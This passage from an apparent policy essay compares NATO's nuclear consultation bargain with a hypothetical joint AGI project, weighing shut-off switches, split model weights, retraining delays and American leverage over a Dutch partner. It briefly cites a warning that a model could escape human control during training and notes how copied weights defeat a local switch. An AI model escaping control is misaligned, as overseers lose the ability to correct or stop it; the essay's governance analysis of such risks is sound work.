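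If a leader overrode a partner in one disagreement out of ten, the partner would have a 4 per cent chance (0.9 to the thirtieth power) of getting through thirty disagreements without being overridden. NATO could stay vague for decades about who decided because nobody had to act on the answer. In an AI project, the first serious disagreement would probably settle who decides.

Frequent decisions could also help the partners. NATO allies had the most influence over questions that came up repeatedly, such as which missiles to build and where to put them, because the Americans would need their help again. A leader that expected to ask for Dutch machines next year would have a reason to give way on some things now. Partners could learn which arguments worked and trade support on one decision for concessions on another.

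Partners in a joint AGI project would find it harder than NATO did to agree on which decisions called for consultation. Firing a nuclear weapon is a distinct event, so NATO could write rules about it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. The same model might check a bank's software for flaws and look for ways into an enemy's network. They propose that a "cartel" of leading countries and companies enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. If that worked, partners could limit consultation to military uses. Otherwise they would have to be consulted about nearly everything or accept having no say in some important uses.

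Danger could also come before any formal decision to deploy. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that someone could steal a model's weights while the project was using the model only internally, or that a model could escape human control during training. Consultation before deployment, modelled on NATO's promise to consult before nuclear use, would then come too late.

| Condition behind the NATO bargain | Would it hold for AGI partners? | Basis for the answer |
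|---|---|---|
| Less fear of war | Probably not, as stronger models bring new dangers | Inference |
| Power to refuse | Partly; the leverage is real but mostly slow | Leverage from Forethought and the German Marshall Fund; timing is inference |
| Status and knowledge from a seat | Yes, though the leader would have more reason to keep secrets | Inference from the December 2026 disclosure |
| Vagueness about who decides | Not for long | Inference |
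| No test of the promise | No, tests would be frequent | Inference from the reviews Hastings-Woodhouse proposes |
| No better option | Mostly for the best models, less so for ordinary uses | German Marshall Fund; Abecassis and colleagues |
| Interest in quick decisions | Divided | Disagreement within Kreps and colleagues |

### One objection, three kinds of say

Suppose the project finishes training a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The American government wants to use it inside the project immediately and sell it soon afterwards. The Dutch government asks for a three-month delay because it thinks banks need time to repair their systems. Setting aside the members' votes, we can consider the other kinds of say the Dutch might have, one at a time.

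If they were only consulted, the Dutch could not stop anything. They could present their evidence, ask for more tests and suggest a compromise, such as letting banks use the model first. They might find support in Washington, as the West Germans did in 1976. The Americans could agree, offer part of what the Dutch wanted, or go ahead and cite urgency. They could also decide before consulting the Dutch, as American officials in 1969 thought their duty to NATO allowed.

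The Dutch would find it harder to win support for restraint in a joint AGI project, because restraint could cost the other partners income. If sales would bring in $10 billion a month, losing three months of them would cost the United States $15.6 billion on its 52 per cent share and an average small founder about $560 million. The other partners would then have a reason to side with the Americans. NATO held its nuclear weapons to prevent a war, so an ally that urged restraint in using them did not cost the others any income.

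A shut-off switch for the data centres in the Netherlands would stop only about 6 per cent of the project's computing power, if the eight partners hosted equal amounts. The Americans might move the work to the remaining machines, where a ninety-day job would take ninety-six days.

A switch for the whole project would stop much more, including safety tests and services that the other partners used, so they would probably press the Dutch to turn everything back on. The switch would also stop only the computers it controlled. Unlike an American bomb in a Dutch vault, a model's weights can be in Texas at the same time, and a ten-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy at ten gigabits a second. The switch would therefore protect the Dutch only if no complete copy existed beyond its reach, and they could not confirm that by inspecting their own sites. The Americans could carry on elsewhere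 if they had a copy, or they could negotiate and keep the next model out of the Netherlands.

Under MacAskill's plan, splitting the weights would let any four founders keep the stored copies locked, so the Dutch and three other founders could stop the Americans from opening them. But developers normally need the whole model to train and test it, so a complete copy could exist before anyone split it. For every new model, the project would have to encrypt the weights on the training computers while partners' inspectors watched.

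Even without a copy, the Americans could train the model again, because they would still have the method, the data and half the computers. If the first run took ninety days on all the project's machines, a second run on half of them would take 180 days. Four partners could thus get the Dutch their three months and about three more. The delay would be shorter if the Americans brought in computers from outside the project. By the count Abecassis and colleagues cite, the United States had nearly fourteen times as much AI computing power in October 2025 as the other six G7 members combined.

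The Americans could also respond outside the project, whatever kind of say the Dutch had. They could cut off access to other American models, as they did to everyone in June 2026, or hint that military protection was in doubt. British ministers worried in 1983 that they would lose American help with Trident if they asked for a second key. In 1986 the United States suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand, which had refused visits by ships that might carry nuclear weapons. A Dutch government might well decide not to use a working switch for fear of such a response.
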